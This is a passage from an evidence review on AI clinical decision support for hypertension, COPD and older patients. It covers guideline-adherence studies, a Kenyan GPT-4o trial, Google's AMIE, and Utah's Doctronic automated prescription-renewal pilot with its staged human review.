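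The number of drugs may explain the result better. Doctors had given a two-drug combination to about 12 of the 34 patients whose blood pressure stayed too high. That leaves 22 on a single drug, the same number as in the whole study. So if the paper counts every two-drug treatment as a combination, nobody on one drug reached the target, while 66 of the 78 on two drugs did. ChatGPT-4 recommended two drugs for 80 patients, only two more than the doctors did, so following it would hardly have changed how intensively the group was treated.

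The study also had an age limit, and its patients were 51 on average. It excluded people with severe kidney disease or unstable heart failure. It therefore did not test the decisions that make treatment difficult in old age, such as whether frailty calls for a looser target or whether to stop one of the dozen drugs a patient takes.

### How often doctors follow guidelines

A model does not have to be perfect to improve on current practice. Deng and colleagues found that the first inhaler matched GOLD's advice for 49.3% of 1,654 COPD patients in China. The rate was 83.5% in group E, whose patients have the most flare-ups, but only 28.7% in group B and 16.2% in group A. Doctors mostly erred by prescribing too much treatment. More than half of all the patients received two bronchodilators and a steroid, a combination that GOLD considers as a first treatment only in group E.

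*Prescription Patterns and Adherence to GOLD 2021 Guidelines* (Kanwal, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of 400 COPD patients in Pakistan received treatment that matched the guideline, 20% received too much and 23% too little. These figures are uncertain, because applying the study's own rules to its table of prescriptions gives a match for 64% to 70% of patients.

The rate also depends on the edition of the GOLD guideline. In 2021, GOLD accepted a single long-acting bronchodilator for group B, and 77 of the 161 group B patients in Pakistan were taking one. Since 2023, GOLD has advised two. Under the newer advice, only 48 of the 161 (30%) would match, almost the same share as in China.

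These rates and the 89.5% to 97.1% that models scored on closed questions about GOLD do not show that models treat COPD better than doctors. A prescription also depends on the price of an inhaler, what the pharmacy stocks and what the patient will accept. Doctors may also lack information. Few of Deng and colleagues' patients had an eosinophil count, which GOLD uses to decide on steroids, whereas a vignette would normally include one.

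### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial that tested whether a model's advice helps when clinicians can see it. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool analysed the notes as the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the clinician could ignore.

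The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an emergency referral. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. The two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for this. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the tool.

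| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.85 | 0.67–1.08 |
| Start of treatment for hypertension | 0.68 | 0.37–1.23 |

Only the difference in treatment plans was statistically significant. Doctors judged the plans from the notes, and clinicians could copy the tool's text into those notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit to patients remains possible. The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect, a halving of the failure rate.

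Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which signal a critical concern, and rated 92% of the tool's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

The trial is weak evidence about geriatric care. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, and most had infections. The trial excluded people who lacked the mental capacity to consent, which would rule out many with dementia. Fourteen days is also far too short for blood pressure treatment to prevent a measurable number of strokes.

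*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same clinics, had more favourable results. It reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits, as judged by independent physicians. All the clinicians surveyed said that the tool had improved their care. Both sets of results could be correct, since many errors do no harm that would show up within two weeks.

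Older rule-based software for hypertension had a similar problem. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* describes a trial by Hicks and colleagues with 2,111 patients. The software raised the rate of prescribing in line with guidelines from 5% to 7%, but did not significantly improve blood pressure control after 18 months.

### Why uptake can matter more than accuracy

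A simple formula shows how much a model could change prescribing:

extra patients treated as the guideline advises = N × u × (m − a)

Here N is the number of patients, u is the share of cases in which the clinician adopts the model's advice, m is how often the model's advice matches the guideline, and a is how often clinicians match the guideline unaided.

Suppose that care for 1,000 COPD patients follows the guideline 49.3% of the time, as in China, and that clinicians fully take up a model's advice 19.5% of the time, as in Kenya. If the model were right 90% of the time, 1,000 × 0.195 × (0.90 − 0.493), or about 79, more patients would receive care that follows the guideline. A perfect model would raise this to 99, while doubling the uptake of the 90% model would raise it to 159. If the model matched the guideline only 63% of the time, as GPT-5 did in Tan and colleagues' conversations, the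 gain at the original uptake would be 27.

The inputs come from different countries and diseases, so these numbers are only an illustration. The formula assumes that clinicians adopt good and bad advice equally often. A clinician who can tell good advice from bad would gain more from the model, and one who adopts bad advice more often than good could do worse than without it.

### Google's AMIE, with actors and in a clinic

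AMIE is a Google research system designed to talk to patients and plan their treatment over several visits. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases, including 20 in cardiology and 20 in lung medicine. Actors played each patient in three text chats with AMIE and three with a doctor, bringing new symptoms or test results each time. Both AMIE and the doctors could consult 627 documents from NICE and BMJ Best Practice.

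AMIE typically reads about six complete guideline documents for a case, drafts four plans and merges them. Reading complete documents should make it less likely to miss an exception on another page than systems that fetch only a few short passages. Specialists judged whether each plan's treatments followed the guidelines, without knowing who had written the plan.

| Treatment in line with guidelines | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
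|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Doctors | 75% | 76% | 81% |

AMIE's plans were also more often appropriate overall at the first visit (88% against 74%), but the difference was not significant later. Working by text chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence that a model can follow guidelines as a case develops. It cannot show that patients benefit, because the patients were actors who took no medication, so there were no missed doses or side effects to observe.

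*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's system, AMIE, in a real clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors could read the conversation or a summary. In 16 of 60 surveys, the doctor reported having no chance to read either. In the other 44, doctors found the preparation helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had changed what they did in 57%. These are doctors' impressions, and an urgent care appointment is a different task from managing COPD over many years.

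There is even less evidence on patients who use a model by themselves. *Application of AI in Hypertension Health Education*, a review, lists several randomised trials of digital tools published between 2020 and 2023, the largest with 417 participants. The work it lists on ChatGPT is of a different kind, such as a study in which two reviewers marked answers to 15 questions.

### Does following the guideline help?

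Trials support many individual recommendations, particularly on lowering blood pressure, but it is harder to establish whether patients do better when their doctor follows a guideline in everyday practice. Deng and colleagues followed their COPD patients for a year and found fewer flare-ups and hospital stays among those whose first inhaler matched GOLD's advice, but no significant difference in deaths. The benefit appeared in GOLD groups B and E but not in group A.

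The patients whose treatment matched were older and sicker at the start, with worse lung function, more symptoms and more flare-ups in the previous year. One would expect them to do worse, so their poorer health does not easily explain why they did better.

The researchers left 345 of the 1,654 patients out of this analysis, 106 because they lost contact with them and 239 because the patients had changed or stopped treatment. People often change an inhaler because it isn't working, so the exclusions may have removed many of the worst results, perhaps more from one group than the other.

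The finding for group B is also hard to attribute to the drugs. Many patients whose treatment did not match the guideline were taking both recommended bronchodilators plus a steroid, and omitting the steroid is unlikely to prevent flare-ups. Doctors probably added it for patients who already seemed at higher risk. Researchers call this confounding by indication. Adjusting for recorded facts cannot fully remove it, because a doctor's impression of a patient rarely appears in the data.

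Deng and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Jochmann and colleagues, in which following GOLD's advice made no apparent difference to flare-ups after a year. The earlier study used an older GOLD edition, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

In group A, following the guideline could still be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce flare-ups, because patients with mild disease would take fewer drugs and avoid the side effects of steroids. The study did not measure those side effects.

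### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, a chatbot from Doctronic has handled renewals of long-term prescriptions for residents of Utah, which waived some of its licensing rules to allow this. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the chatbot to renew drugs including common blood pressure tablets, several COPD inhalers, and donepezil and memantine for dementia. The chatbot can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

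The system first verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the prescription label and checks for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement reduces human review in stages.

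| Stage | Doctors' review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in its first stage after seven months, and describes a second stage in which the company would check only 10% of cases. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the queried cases, 3% of all recommended renewals still had neither doctor's approval. At that rate, 1,000 automatic renewals would include about 30 that two doctors would have questioned, and a 10% sample would catch about three of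 them. The system also erred towards caution, since doctors considered 31% of its clinical referrals unnecessary. The state has begun an independent review.

In its proposal, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent care consultations in which the system's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Agreement on urgent problems is weak evidence that the system can safely renew prescriptions for someone with several chronic diseases.

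The programme has also caused a dispute over who should oversee it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first stage and that the company must show consistent safety before moving to the next. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

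For frail older people, the main risk may be that an old prescription continues for too long. Stopping a drug is sometimes the right choice, but the system can only refer that decision to a doctor. The permitted list includes both donepezil and oxybutynin, a bladder drug that blocks the chemical messenger donepezil is meant to increase. The system's interaction check should catch this pair, but it relies partly on patients reporting what they take, and someone with Alzheimer's disease may not remember. Access to medical records would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the state should require that access.

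About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Small numbers limit how reassuring the safety record can be. If none of n patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as

3 / n

which is 1.2% for the first 250 patients. Doctors also approve every renewal at this stage, so the record does not show how safe the system would be without them.

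The programme could still help patients by making them less likely to run out of tablets, a benefit that no guideline test measures. But the agreement's main benchmarks are approval rates, agreement with doctors, technical success, requests for a human, patient satisfaction and speed. The benchmarks do not include blood pressure or COPD flare-ups, although the company must review clinical outcomes every year and report any harm it learns of to a patient's health from a renewal.
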